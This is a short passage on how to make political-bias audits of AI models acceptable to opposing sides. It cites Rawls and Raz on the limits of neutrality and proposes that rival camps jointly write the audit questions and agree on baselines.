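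This works less well when people can predict whom the procedure will favour. A new party won't agree to divide airtime by past votes, and a conservative who thinks that most newspapers lean left won't agree to count newspapers. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) cites John Rawls's argument that neutrality of procedure, of aim and of effect can't all be achieved together. Even hiding outlets' names from a model, which would treat all outlets alike, would predictably hurt those that had earned a reputation for accuracy and help those with a reputation for making things up.

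The same paper cites Joseph Raz's view that neutrality can be a matter of degree, which suggests a more modest aim. People from opposing sides could each write half of an audit's questions and agree on the baselines before anyone runs it. They would still disagree about some of the results, but neither could say the other had designed the test alone.
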